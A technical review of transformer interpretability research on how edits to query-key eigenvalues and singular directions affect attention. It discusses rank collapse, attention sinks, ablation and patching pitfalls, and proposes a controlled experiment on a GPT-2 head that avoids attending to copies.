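Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens with value vectors (4, 1) and (2, 1), so its output is (3, 1). Raising the first token's score by 1 increases its weight from 50 to 73 per cent and changes the output to about (3.46, 1). If both scores rise by 1, the weights and output stay the same. If both value vectors are (4, 1), raising only the first score still changes the weights, but the output stays at (4, 1).

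A score change therefore has no first-order effect on the output if it is the same for every attended token, or if the attended tokens have the same value vector. In both cases the exact effect is also zero, however large the edit. A large change in an attention map may have very little effect downstream.

The product a_1 a_2 also makes small edits less effective when attention is already sharp. Large edits are different, as these changes in the first token's weight show (in percentage points):

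| Weight before the edit | Score lowered by 1: formula | Score lowered by 1: exact | Score lowered by 5: formula | Score lowered by 5: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | −23 | −125 | −49 |
| 90% | −9 | −13 | −45 | −84 |
| 99% | −1 | −2 | −5 | −59 |

The formula is useful for gentle edits, but it can be badly wrong when an edit removes a head's strongest directions.

For a spectral edit, the score changes have a simple form. Deleting singular direction k changes the score of a token with vector y_j by:

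δ_j = −σ_k (x · u_k)(y_j · v_k) / √d_k

Even when σ_k is large, this deletion matters only if the current token has a component along u_k, the attended tokens differ along v_k, and those differences correlate with differences in their value vectors.

In the GPT-2 head that avoids copies, moving attention from one copy of "red" to another would not change the head's output if both copies have the same value vector. Moving it from "blue" to "red" would change the output in proportion to the difference between their value vectors. The case study calculated only the attention scores.

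The change's effect on the next layer depends on the existing length of the token's residual-stream vector, because the model normalises that vector before the layer uses it. For example, a change of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns it by about 6 degrees if the vector has length 10, but by about 0.6 degrees if it has length 100.

### Why repeated attention can make tokens alike

Each head outputs an average, and repeated averaging through many layers can make token vectors increasingly similar. When all the vectors in a text become identical, the matrix containing them has rank one, so researchers call this rank collapse.

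Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, analysed networks with only attention layers, without skip connections or MLPs. To measure how much the tokens differ, they subtract from every token vector the common vector that leaves the smallest remainder, R. After one layer with a single head, the new remainder R′ satisfies:

|R′| ≤ (4 |W_QK| |W_V| / √d_k) |R|³

The bars here stand for norms based on sums of absolute entries, so the bound does not depend directly on singular values.

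The cube arises because R enters the calculation three times. Differences in how tokens attend come only from the R W_QK R^T part of the scores, which contains R twice. The vectors they average also differ only through R, which adds the third. If the factor in brackets is 1 and |R| starts at 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. This is the "doubly exponential" rate in the paper's subtitle.

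Dong and colleagues then removed the skip connections from BERT, Albert and XLNet and ran the models on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. Token vectors quickly became alike in all three, both before and after training. Skip connections add each token's earlier vector to the new average. The researchers prove that, with these connections, infinitely many choices of weights preserve the differences between tokens at any depth, though not necessarily all choices do.

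*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a result that skip connections can fail to prevent the harm unless the weights are also large. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, but *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026) summarises a later proof that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to the maximum. The position of the normalisation step also matters. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) studies decoders that normalise after adding each layer's output to the residual stream, and finds that attention amplifies the similarity between tokens at the start of training, by an amount that depends on how much attention contributes to each layer.

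Shrinking W_QK lowers the limit on how different the tokens can remain. If W_QK is zero and there is no mask, every token takes the same average, so a single layer of pure attention makes all of them identical. But the theorem gives only an upper limit. It does not imply that enlarging W_QK will keep tokens apart, or that a moderate edit to a model with skip connections will cause collapse.

### When eigenvalue signs draw tokens together

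The averaging step in attention can only bring token representations closer together. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that the same is true of repeated attention as a whole, but tokens can also move apart, because a head multiplies the average by its value weights and the model adds the result to the token's existing vector.

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* analyses when this happens. It treats depth as continuous time, so that each token's vector moves at a rate given by the head's output:

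dx_l/dt = Σ a_lj x_j V

Here a_lj is the attention weight that token l gives token j, and V is a square value matrix.

A one-dimensional example with two tokens, at 1 and −1, shows why the signs matter. The query-key and value matrices are single numbers, w and v. When w = 1, each token's score is 1 with itself and −1 with the other, so it gives 88 per cent of its attention to itself. The attention-weighted average of the two positions is then 0.76 for the token at 1. If v = −1, both tokens move towards zero at a rate of 0.76. If w changes to −1 and v stays the same, each token attends mostly to the other, the average becomes −0.76 and the tokens move apart.

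The pair moves apart if w and v have the same sign and together if their signs differ, for any positive starting distance. Flipping the sign of a query-key eigenvalue can therefore make a converging pair diverge without changing the value weights.

For larger matrices, the analysis combines the query-key matrix W_QK and the value matrix V into M = W_QK (V^T)^-1, leaving out the positive scaling factor. If M is symmetric, the distances between tokens, measured on a scale that M defines, never decrease when all its eigenvalues are positive and never increase when all are negative. When M has only negative eigenvalues and W_QK only positive ones, every token converges to zero. Another theorem states that tokens grow without limit if V has only positive eigenvalues and the tokens all start on the same side of a certain plane.

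Two token vectors can both grow without limit while their directions become more similar. In the paper's simulations, diverging tokens formed a few groups whose members moved along similar paths.

The effect of position depends on how the model represents it. Adding a position vector at every layer only shifts the solution, so tokens that would have converged to zero converge to the negatives of their position vectors instead. GPT-2 adds position only once, at the input, so this result does not apply to it directly. Rotary embeddings make the query-key product depend on how far apart two tokens are in the sequence, which can break the conditions for convergence. In a trained model tested without its normalisation and MLPs, the lengths of the token vectors and the distances between them grew faster with rotary embeddings than with fixed position vectors.

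The theory leaves out normalisation and MLPs and assumes the same weights at every depth. It also assumes an invertible value matrix, and the theorem on convergence to zero assumes that W_QK has only positive eigenvalues. An ordinary narrow head cannot meet either condition, because its matrices have low rank.

To test whether convergence harms complete models, the researchers trained models whose weights they constrained to fit each case:

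| Constraint on the symmetric part of M | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.37 | 71.80% |
| All eigenvalues negative (convergence) | 33.05 | 71.34% |
| Half negative, half positive | 32.78 | 71.60% |
| All eigenvalues positive (divergence) | 32.07 | 71.96% |

Convergence gave the worst results and divergence the best, but the differences are small. The results are averages over five runs, and the tables give no measure of variation between runs.

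The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of query-key edits. The three constrained models differed in how the value matrix related to the query-key matrix, but in all of them the symmetric part of W_QK had only positive eigenvalues. Enforcing the constraint requires an invertible query matrix, which a single head in the language model does not have, so the constraint presumably applied to each layer's combined matrices and left individual heads free to have eigenvalues of both signs.

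Another experiment did change the query-key matrix, by subtracting a learned positive multiple of the identity matrix. This lowers every eigenvalue of the symmetric part by the same amount. In a model with rotary embeddings, perplexity fell from 32.35 to 32.09. The edit also discourages same-token attention, so the improvement may be unrelated to whether tokens converge across layers.

### What the softmax does to weak directions

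Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, studied the spectrum of the matrix of scaled scores between all ℓ tokens in a text, rather than the spectra of weight matrices discussed so far. They asked how the matrix's singular values change when the softmax turns the scores into attention weights.

They simplify the problem by replacing the score table with a diagonal matrix that contains its singular values. In this model, each token gives itself a score of s and every other token a score of zero. Without a mask, its weight on itself is:

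e^s / (e^s + ℓ − 1)

A token gives about half its attention weight to itself when the singular value s equals ln(ℓ), where ℓ is the number of tokens. For a text of 1,024 tokens, that is about 6.9. At this length, a singular value of 10 gives the token itself 96 per cent of the weight, while a singular value of 3 gives it only 2 per cent.

If k singular values are far above the line and the rest are far below it, the softmax preserves the k strong directions and flattens the others into one average. In a long text where k is small compared with ℓ, the attention matrix then has k + 1 singular values close to 1 and the rest close to zero.

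Making attention more even reduces its rank less when there is a causal mask, as in GPT-2. If all scores are zero and there is no mask, every token gets the same average of the whole text, so the attention matrix has rank one. With a causal mask, the first token gets only its own value, the second gets the average of the first two values, and so on. For 512 tokens, the squared singular values add up to 1 without the mask and about 6.8 with it. Li and Yao prove that if the number of strong directions, k, is fixed and the weak scores stay bounded, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) approaches k + 1 without a mask but grows with the logarithm of the text's length with a causal mask. An edit that makes a GPT-style head attend evenly would therefore not make all its outputs identical.

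Real score tables are not diagonal, and Li and Yao use a counterexample to show that no general rule can rely on singular values alone. A table of identical scores can have the same singular values as a diagonal table with one strong entry. The softmax turns the table of identical scores into completely even attention, so the strong direction disappears.

The model also fits the stable rank of GPT-2's attention matrices poorly. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank was 1.18 for the real matrices and 27.5 for the diagonal versions. The two sets of singular values had become closer on average as texts grew longer, but mainly because both contained many small values. Attention sinks may explain part of the gap, since a head that sends nearly all its attention to the first token has an attention matrix with a stable rank near 1.

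The threshold is also hard to apply to real scores. If the scores in a 1,024-token text have a typical size of 1 and the head has 64 equally strong directions, each singular value is about 128, far above the threshold of 6.9.

The result offers one reason why deleting weak directions often does little harm, as in the experiments on Llama. But a weak direction can still matter when two tokens' scores are otherwise close. Suppose strong directions give two tokens a score of 10 each, and a weak direction adds 0.5 to one and subtracts 0.5 from the other. The first token then gets 73 per cent of the attention they share, and deleting the weak direction would make their shares equal. The effect on the residual stream again depends on how much the tokens' value vectors differ.

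### How representations change later attention

An edited head changes the residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys. If we ignore normalisation, learned constants and rotary embeddings, a head in the next layer has attention scores H W_QK H^T, where the rows of H are the tokens' hidden states. The edit can therefore alter that head's attention by changing H, even if the head's own W_QK stays the same.

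Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tested this by editing the singular values of H. They first looked for signs that the first token was about to become an attention sink. They count it as a sink once at least half of a layer's heads give it more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. When they compared prompts in the same model and at the same layer, the spectrum of the hidden states helped to predict the sink, most clearly two to three layers before it formed.

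The intervention subtracts the average token vector from H, computes the singular value decomposition of the remainder, and multiplies the 32 largest singular values by factors learned from other prompts. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the factors come from the difference between prompts close to forming a sink and prompts further from forming one. In GPT-OSS, they come from prompts with strong and weak later sinks. The edit leaves the singular directions and the average token vector unchanged, and rescales the singular values to preserve the sum of their squares.

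The controls use random sets of factors, with the strength adjusted so that the hidden states change by the same amount. The edit takes place after the layer has computed its attention, so it can affect attention only in later layers. Yang and Song confirmed that the sink measure in the edited layer did not change in any run.

These are the differences in later sink strength between applying the learned factors and applying them in reverse, for the two models with published ranges for the random edits:

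| Model | Size of edit | Learned edit | Middle 95% of random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 2.5% | −0.015 | −0.012 to 0.009 |
| GLM-Z1 | 5% | −0.030 | −0.028 to 0.022 |
| GLM-Z1 | 10% | −0.050 | −0.046 to 0.034 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.5% | +0.056 | −0.055 to 0.055 |

In Qwen2.5, a 5 per cent edit gave a difference of −0.008. In GPT-OSS, the effect was positive for all 30 new prompts. Yang and Song had fixed the layer, factors and outcome before testing these prompts.

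This is good evidence that the singular values of hidden states affect later attention. It is weaker evidence that the learned factors are special, because their effects only just exceed the range of those from random factors. Surprisingly, making the spectrum more like that of a prompt close to forming a sink weakened the later sink in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, so the spectrum does not control sink strength in a simple way.

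Yang and Song traced the Qwen2.5 effect to the next layer, where attention to the first token was 2.1 percentage points lower with the learned factors than with the reversed ones. The first token's score also fell relative to that of its strongest competitor, and the two changes had the same sign in 97.7 per cent of cases. Much of that agreement follows from the softmax because both measures come from the same attention weights, but the test shows that the change occurs in the next layer's scores.

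The effect of an edit can change greatly within a layer or two. When Yang and Song edited GPT-OSS one layer earlier, the disturbance at the original editing point was slightly larger than the one produced by editing there directly, and almost all of the targeted spectral change survived. But the hidden-state change had rotated, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the change from the direct edit, and much of the effect on the sink was gone. In Qwen2.5, only 24 per cent of the spectral change survived one layer, and the cosine similarity was 0.18. The size of a disturbance in the residual stream is therefore a poor predictor of its later effect.

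The same problem would affect edits to W_QK. If a researcher edits several layers, attention in the later layers changes because both their weights and their inputs have changed. Running the edited layers on the original model's hidden states would isolate the direct effect of the weight edits.

### What researchers have measured directly

Kalvakolanu measured hidden states in a trained GPT-2 small after an edit that kept only the largest eighth of the singular values of every attention weight matrix. At layer 8, the effective rank of the hidden states fell from 4.21 to 3.55, and the average cosine similarity between tokens rose from 0.61 to 0.69, meaning the tokens became more alike. Effective rank also fell in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M.

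The same kind of truncation had the opposite effect in untrained networks. In a small eight-layer transformer, it raised the final effective rank from 17.5 to 39.9, averaged over ten random initializations. Results from random weights may therefore not reliably predict how an edit affects a trained model.

The truncation also reduced the strength of the value-output product by about 24 per cent. To see whether this explained the result, Kalvakolanu scaled the original value and output weights down to the same strength without removing any directions. In trained GPT-2, this produced 17 per cent of the fall in effective rank. Kalvakolanu attributes the other 83 per cent to the choice of directions. But the scaled model kept its original query and key weights, so the 83 per cent also includes any effect of truncating them.

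In a separate control, Kalvakolanu rescaled only the queries and keys, to match the reduced size of the scores, and found no reliable effect. He ran this control only in untrained networks, so the claim that softer attention plays almost no independent role remains untested in trained models. The measurements also come from a small set of sentences, and the comparison of causes in GPT-2 covers only one layer. The baseline effective rank in that comparison is 3.16, but it is 4.21 in the earlier result for the same model and layer, and the paper does not explain the difference.

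The main studies of query-key edits do not measure how the edits change hidden states. Shihab and colleagues deleted leading directions and measured the effect on attention and wrong answers. The hallucination edit must have changed the representations that reached later, unedited layers, because attention in those layers shifted even on the same text, but the study does not report the size or directions of the change.

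The missing experiment is to edit only W_Q and W_K in a trained model and record every layer's hidden states on the same texts before and after. Comparing how much each edited head's attention and output change would show how often a visible shift in attention has little effect on the output because the value vectors are alike. Measuring effective rank and token similarity in later layers would show whether the edit makes representations more uniform. Repeating the test with random edits of equal size would show whether any such effect depends on the chosen directions.

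## When does an intervention show that spectral structure causes attention behaviour?

An edit shows that spectral structure causes attention behaviour only if it changes attention in the running model, and does so differently from random edits of the same size. No known edit to the eigenvalues of a query-key matrix has met both conditions. The closest evidence comes from experiments that remove the parts of token vectors that align with a few singular directions of W_QK, without changing W_QK itself.

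### Four different claims

Researchers can use a single edit to support four claims:

- The edit changes attention.
- The edited directions matter more than other directions.
- A spectral property, such as the sign of the eigenvalues, explains the change, and not just the size of the edit.
- The head's attention explains the model's output.

The first claim needs attention weights from the running model, recorded on the same text before and after the edit. The GPT-2 case study, *The self hating attention head*, doesn't report them. Testing several edit strengths also helps. If a 10 per cent change shifts attention a little and larger changes shift it further, the head probably uses those directions normally. If nothing happens until the edit removes them completely, the edit may have broken the head.

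For the second claim, the edit has to outperform random edits of the same size. Tiwari and colleagues measured size by the number of directions edited, while Shihab and colleagues measured it by the change to the weights. Matching the change to the weights is better, but it doesn't guarantee equal changes in scores. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 3, and two tokens each have a coordinate of 0.1 along it. Another direction has a singular value of 1, and the same tokens each have a coordinate of 2. Deleting the first direction changes the score by 0.03, and deleting the second changes it by 4. A second set of controls should therefore match the typical change in scores on real text.

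The third claim requires separating the values in a spectrum from the directions they belong to. An experimenter can change the values while keeping the directions, or assign the same values to different directions. Attention generally changes in both cases, so an experiment can show at most that certain values matter in certain directions. Shihab and colleagues report that changes in spectral concentration came before changes in accuracy, but this timing is weaker evidence because a third factor could have caused both.

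Part of the fourth claim is true by construction. W_Q and W_K affect the output only through attention weights, so if editing them changes the model's answer, a change in attention must have caused it. For the same reason, restoring all the original attention weights in every edited head always restores the original answer, so this test provides no evidence. Restoring only some of the weights is more useful. In the Llama experiment, for example, researchers could restore only the attention that relevant tokens lost, then count how many binding errors disappear. They should also test the edited model on unrelated tasks, because an edit that damages performance generally is weak evidence about any one ability.

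### Unusual activations and backup routes

Disabling a component can give the rest of the model inputs it never normally receives. An informal post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. The strength of a feature linked to induction fell by 57 per cent when one attention head's output was set to zero, but rose by 7 per cent when the output was replaced with its average. This may be because a head can add nearly the same vector to every token, and zeroing the head removes that constant as well as any information the head carries. The disagreement appeared with all three autoencoders trained for the test, but only in one layer of one model.

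*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes another approach, which takes the activations that should not matter if a hypothesis is true, replaces them with activations from a different text, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The model produced each replacement activation on actual text, although the combination may still be unusual.

Spectral edits can also push a head's attention scores outside their normal range. Suppose a token's score with itself is 5, with the positive eigenvalues contributing 30 and the negative ones −25. Removing the negative eigenvalues raises the score to 30, and reversing them at half strength raises it to 42.5. Both could be far higher than any score the head normally produces. Weakening the negative eigenvalues by 10 per cent raises the score only to 7.5, so it is a more realistic test.

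An edit can also seem to do nothing because other components compensate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the right name when the heads that usually do so are disabled. A small change in the output therefore doesn't prove that the edited head was unimportant. Holding later components at their original activations can reveal an effect that they would otherwise cancel.

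A model can also compensate for disabled heads by reasoning in writing. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) found that turning off the three heads most important for recognising relations in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. Accuracy returned to 100 per cent when the model could reason in writing first. Anyone who tested the model only with written reasoning would have concluded that those heads don't matter.

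Testing heads one at a time can miss ways they depend on each other. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found that language models contain several small groups of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads.

### Dormant directions

Researchers often test a direction by patching, which means running the model on two prompts and copying the activation's component along that direction from one run into the other. *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on both prompts without patching.

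Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, but it does not affect anything later in the model. The second coordinate would affect the output, but it is zero for both prompts. Copying either coordinate from the first prompt to the second leaves the output unchanged. Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 instead changes the second prompt's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which changes the output. The diagonal therefore looks like the direction that carries the information, even though the model normally uses neither coordinate.

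Deleting a singular direction from W_QK can show that the direction is able to affect attention without showing that the head relies on it. Suppose two directions always add 5 and −5 to the same scores. Their contributions cancel, so deleting both has no effect, but deleting only one changes all those scores by 5.

### Why regression cannot establish the route

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a change in attention. Shihab and colleagues used a regression to estimate this share for their edit's effect on errors.

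A regression of this kind can identify the wrong head as the cause of errors. Suppose an edit disrupts heads A and B, but only B affects the answer. If the prompts that disrupt A most also disrupt B most, A's attention will predict the errors in a regression that leaves out B's. Researchers can avoid this by randomly giving A either its original or its edited attention on each prompt, independently of B's attention. A's attention would then no longer predict the errors.

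The result of an intervention can depend on whether the experimenter starts from the original model or the edited one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a correct answer and an edit disables both. Restoring the first head in the edited model brings back the correct answer, which suggests that this head accounts for the edit's whole effect. But disabling it in the original model changes nothing, because the second head is still working, and that result suggests the first head doesn't matter. An experimenter needs both tests, plus one that changes the two heads together.

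### Removing the signals that a head reads

Researchers can edit the token vectors that W_QK multiplies instead of editing W_QK itself. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, did this in GPT-2 small, using 256 prompts of the "John and Mary" type. They studied cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token, leaving out attention to the first token.

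For each case, they split the score into contributions from the head's 64 singular directions, with the learned constants folded into the matrix. They classed the largest set of contributions that summed to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. For example, if the contributions were 9, 6, 3, 1, −2 and −3, the last four would sum to −1, so the signal would be the 9 and the 6. In the real heads, the signal usually had at most 20 directions and often only two or three.

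The number of directions depended on what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one direction, while a duplicate-token head used many, presumably because it has to compare whole tokens. The directions in the signal weren't just those with the largest singular values, so their small number depends on where the token vectors lie as well as on the spectrum.

Franco and Crovella then traced each signal to the earlier heads that wrote it. They tested these links by subtracting the signal or adding it a second time. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of the head's other singular directions, chosen at random. Removing a signal usually weakened the model's preference for the right name, and adding it strengthened that preference. The edits were tiny, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between a token's vector before and after an edit at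 the receiving head's input.

The effect on the head's attention score was almost guaranteed, because the method selects the contributions that raise it most. The effect on the model's choice of name is better evidence because it was not guaranteed in this way. The control is weaker than it looks, because its random directions come from those already classed as noise and match the signal directions in number but not necessarily in strength.

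Researchers should measure an intervention's effects on attention and output separately, because the two can move in opposite directions. When Franco and Crovella removed signals at the input to one of the heads that copy names, the head's attention score fell but the model's preference for the correct name grew.

### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, made this approach precise. For a head that attends to a certain token, they look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

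Their solution replaces the softmax with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. If relative attention falls to zero, the token gets at most an equal share of the attention, or 5 per cent if there are 20 tokens. But a token can have high relative attention and still receive almost no attention. With scores of 4, 10, −10 and −10, the first token is 7.3 above the average of the others but gets only 0.2 per cent of the attention, because the second token gets nearly all of it. Removing signals until relative attention reaches zero can therefore remove more than necessary.

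Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, solve this by using the real softmax. Their method, ACC++, treats every pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction as a separate candidate. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating the procedure for earlier heads produces a graph of the signals behind the model's answer.

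The graphs are much smaller than those from the 2025 method. These are the average numbers of links on the names task:

| Model | 2025 method | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

Most ACC++ signals use only one singular direction. For models with rotary embeddings, the method applies the rotation to the token vectors, so each head keeps one W_QK with one set of directions.

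By design, removing the selected signals stops the head from attending to the token, so this result alone can't show that singular directions are special. The small number of directions the method needs is better evidence. A useful control would count how many it needs when it uses random perpendicular directions that span the same space. In further tests on the names task, removing some of the signals often affected the model's performance while barely changing the residual stream.

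The signals also depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy names receives very different signals depending on which of the two names in the prompt comes first. A direction that seems unimportant on one set of prompts may therefore matter on another, so it makes sense to test weight edits on varied text.

These methods explain only why a head attends to a token, which is an important limitation for studying the head that avoids copies. Franco and Crovella (2024) found that heads use a different small set of directions when they are not attending to a token, and that strongly negative contributions help determine this. They didn't trace where those contributions come from.

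### Replacing the whole query-key matrix

Deleting a structure tests whether a head needs it. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, tested whether a simple structure was enough. They trained a transformer with three layers of eight heads to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector:

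a_n = c a_(n−1) + d

The model has to infer c and d from the sequence. In the last layer, W_QK looked roughly like the identity matrix, which would make heads attend to similar vectors. The matrix that determines what these heads write looked like a negative identity, so Bhargav and Gu proposed that the heads subtract similar vectors to correct an earlier estimate.

To test the first part, they replaced W_QK in five of the eight heads. They filled W_Q with random numbers and set W_K^T to the pseudoinverse of W_Q, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The resulting W_QK keeps only the part of a vector that lies in a random 64-dimensional subspace. The model's mean squared error stayed at 0.0001.

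This edit changes the spectrum drastically, since the new matrix is symmetric, with 64 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest zero. Heads of this shape normally have 64 negative eigenvalues, so the result suggests that these five heads don't need them for this task.

However, Bhargav and Gu report no control replacement, such as a random matrix of the same size or a negative identity. The error rate might have stayed low with those too, especially with three heads in the layer unchanged. When they replaced the outputs of the middle layer's heads with averages, the error rose only to 0.0002, and they concluded that those heads mattered little. They don't report the same test for the five heads they edited. Rounding also hides small effects, since any error between 0.00005 and 0.00015 appears as 0.0001.

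### Removing features that direct attention

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used query and key weights to predict which learned features direct attention in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each feature's direction by W_Q and W_K for every head in the next layer. This gives a score from any feature to any other, and a softmax turns these scores into simulated attention.

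They then selected two groups of features. A "query specialist" gives more than 95 per cent of its simulated attention to ten features in at least one head. A "key hub" receives, on average, more than 25 per cent of the simulated attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

To test the predictions, Liu and Deng removed each selected feature from the residual stream, using the text that activated it most strongly. They compared the effect on attention with that of removing an unselected feature, which was active at the same position and had a direction vector of the same length. They ran 35 sets of tests with up to 100 pairs in each:

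| Measure across the sets | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of the selected feature's effect to the control's | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Share of pairs where the selected feature had the larger effect | 93–100% | 88–98% |

These differences are very large, but vectors of equal length don't guarantee edits of equal size. Removing a feature subtracts its vector multiplied by its current strength, and the chosen texts made the selected feature as strong as possible. The ratio can also be very large when the control has almost no effect.

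The study is good evidence that query and key weights can predict which features affect attention in a running model. It doesn't test a spectral property, because the selection uses the whole matrices without separating out their eigenvalues or singular values. The tests also measured only attention, not the model's answers.

### How the main spectral experiments compare

The main experiments differ in what they edit and how they test the result:

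| Study | Object edited | Control | Dose | In-model test | Downstream measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The self hating attention head* | negative eigenvalues of S in one head | none | multiplied by 1.1, 0 and −0.5 | none | none |
| Shihab and colleagues | largest singular values of W_Q and W_K | random changes with the same singular values, and others | four strengths in Llama | entropy and attention on relevant tokens, for the main edit only | reasoning benchmarks |
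| Tiwari and colleagues | largest singular values of W_QK | equal number of random singular directions | removal and reversal | attention to the image | invented objects, general tests |
| Li and colleagues | keys of highlighted tokens | random directions | tuned for each task | model run with edited keys | task accuracy |
| Bao and colleagues | size and trace of W_QK during training | size penalty alone | several penalty strengths | entropy | perplexity |
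| Gupta and colleagues | singular values of W_K during training | clamped or frozen weights | one strength | entropy | validation loss |
| Franco and Crovella (2024) | token vectors along selected singular directions | equal number of other singular directions | removed or added once | head's attention score | preference for the right name |
| Bhargav and Gu | all of W_QK in five heads | none | full replacement | model run with new matrices | prediction error |

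Shihab and colleagues use the widest range of controls. The GPT-2 case study has the most specific hypothesis about eigenvalues but the weakest test.

### A decisive test for the GPT-2 head

The hypothesis is that the head's positive eigenvalues make tokens attend to their own category, while its negative eigenvalues keep them from attending to copies. Let S₋ be the part of S that contains only the negative eigenvalues. To multiply these eigenvalues by α in the running model, an experimenter would add this to each score before scaling:

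(α − 1) x S₋ y^T

This leaves the skew-symmetric part and the learned constants unchanged. It also removes the need to find an ordinary W_Q and W_K for the edited matrix, which is usually impossible. Testing values of α such as 1.1, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 would show whether the effect begins with small changes.

At each dose, the experiment needs two comparisons. One multiplies the positive eigenvalues by a factor β that changes the matrix by the same amount:

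(1 − β)² Σ λ₊² = (1 − α)² Σ λ₋²

Here λ₊ and λ₋ are the positive and negative eigenvalues. The other comparison makes the same changes in value as the main edit, but along random perpendicular directions within the 128-dimensional space that S uses. For α below 1, every token with a component along those directions also gets a higher score with itself under this control, so the control tests more than the algebra already guarantees.

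The red and blue example shows what to measure. These are red's scores after edits of equal size:

| Edit | Score for blue | Score for red | Score for cat | Blue minus red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative eigenvalue removed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive eigenvalue halved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random direction added (average) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Red's score with itself rises by 1 in both the second and fourth rows, so it can't distinguish the learned direction from a random one, but the gap between blue's and red's scores can. In the running model, an experimenter can calculate this gap as the logarithm of the ratio of blue's attention weight to red's, because the other tokens scale both weights by the same factor, which cancels.

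The texts should include ordinary prose as well as word lists, with categories that were not used to derive the original rules. Each tested token should follow both a copy of itself and another member of its category, with some texts placing the copy first and others the category member. A few hundred random edits would show how much the gap varies by chance. Some of these should change attention scores on real text by as much as the spectral edit typically does, since random directions may barely overlap with the token vectors. The experimenter should also run the test both with the normalisation gains left in the token vectors and with the gains absorbed into the weights, because this choice changes the eigenvalues.

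The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Weakening the negative eigenvalues shrinks the gap more than at least 95% of random edits do, while category members stay well ahead of unrelated tokens. Weakening the positive ones lowers both copies and category members but leaves the gap. | Supports the eigenvalue account of the head |
| Random edits shrink the gap just as much. | Refutes the claim that the head's own negative directions are special |
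| The scores for copies rise, but copies still receive little attention even when α is 0. | Something else also keeps attention away from copies |
| Copies and category members both lose their lead over unrelated tokens. | The edit disrupts the head as a whole |

The same runs should record next-token predictions, both where a category repeats and where it doesn't. If the edit changes predictions mainly where a category repeats, the next run should restore only the original attention to copies and rescale the other weights. If attention to copies caused the change, predictions should then move back towards the original ones.

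If predictions hardly change, later layers may have compensated. Holding one later layer at a time at its original activations would show which layers cancel the effect and which pass it on. Holding all of them at once wouldn't show whether they compensated, because the head is in the second layer and most of its normal influence also passes through the later ones. If the effect stays small whichever layers are held, singly or in groups, the eigenvalues may explain where this head attends without explaining much of what the model predicts.
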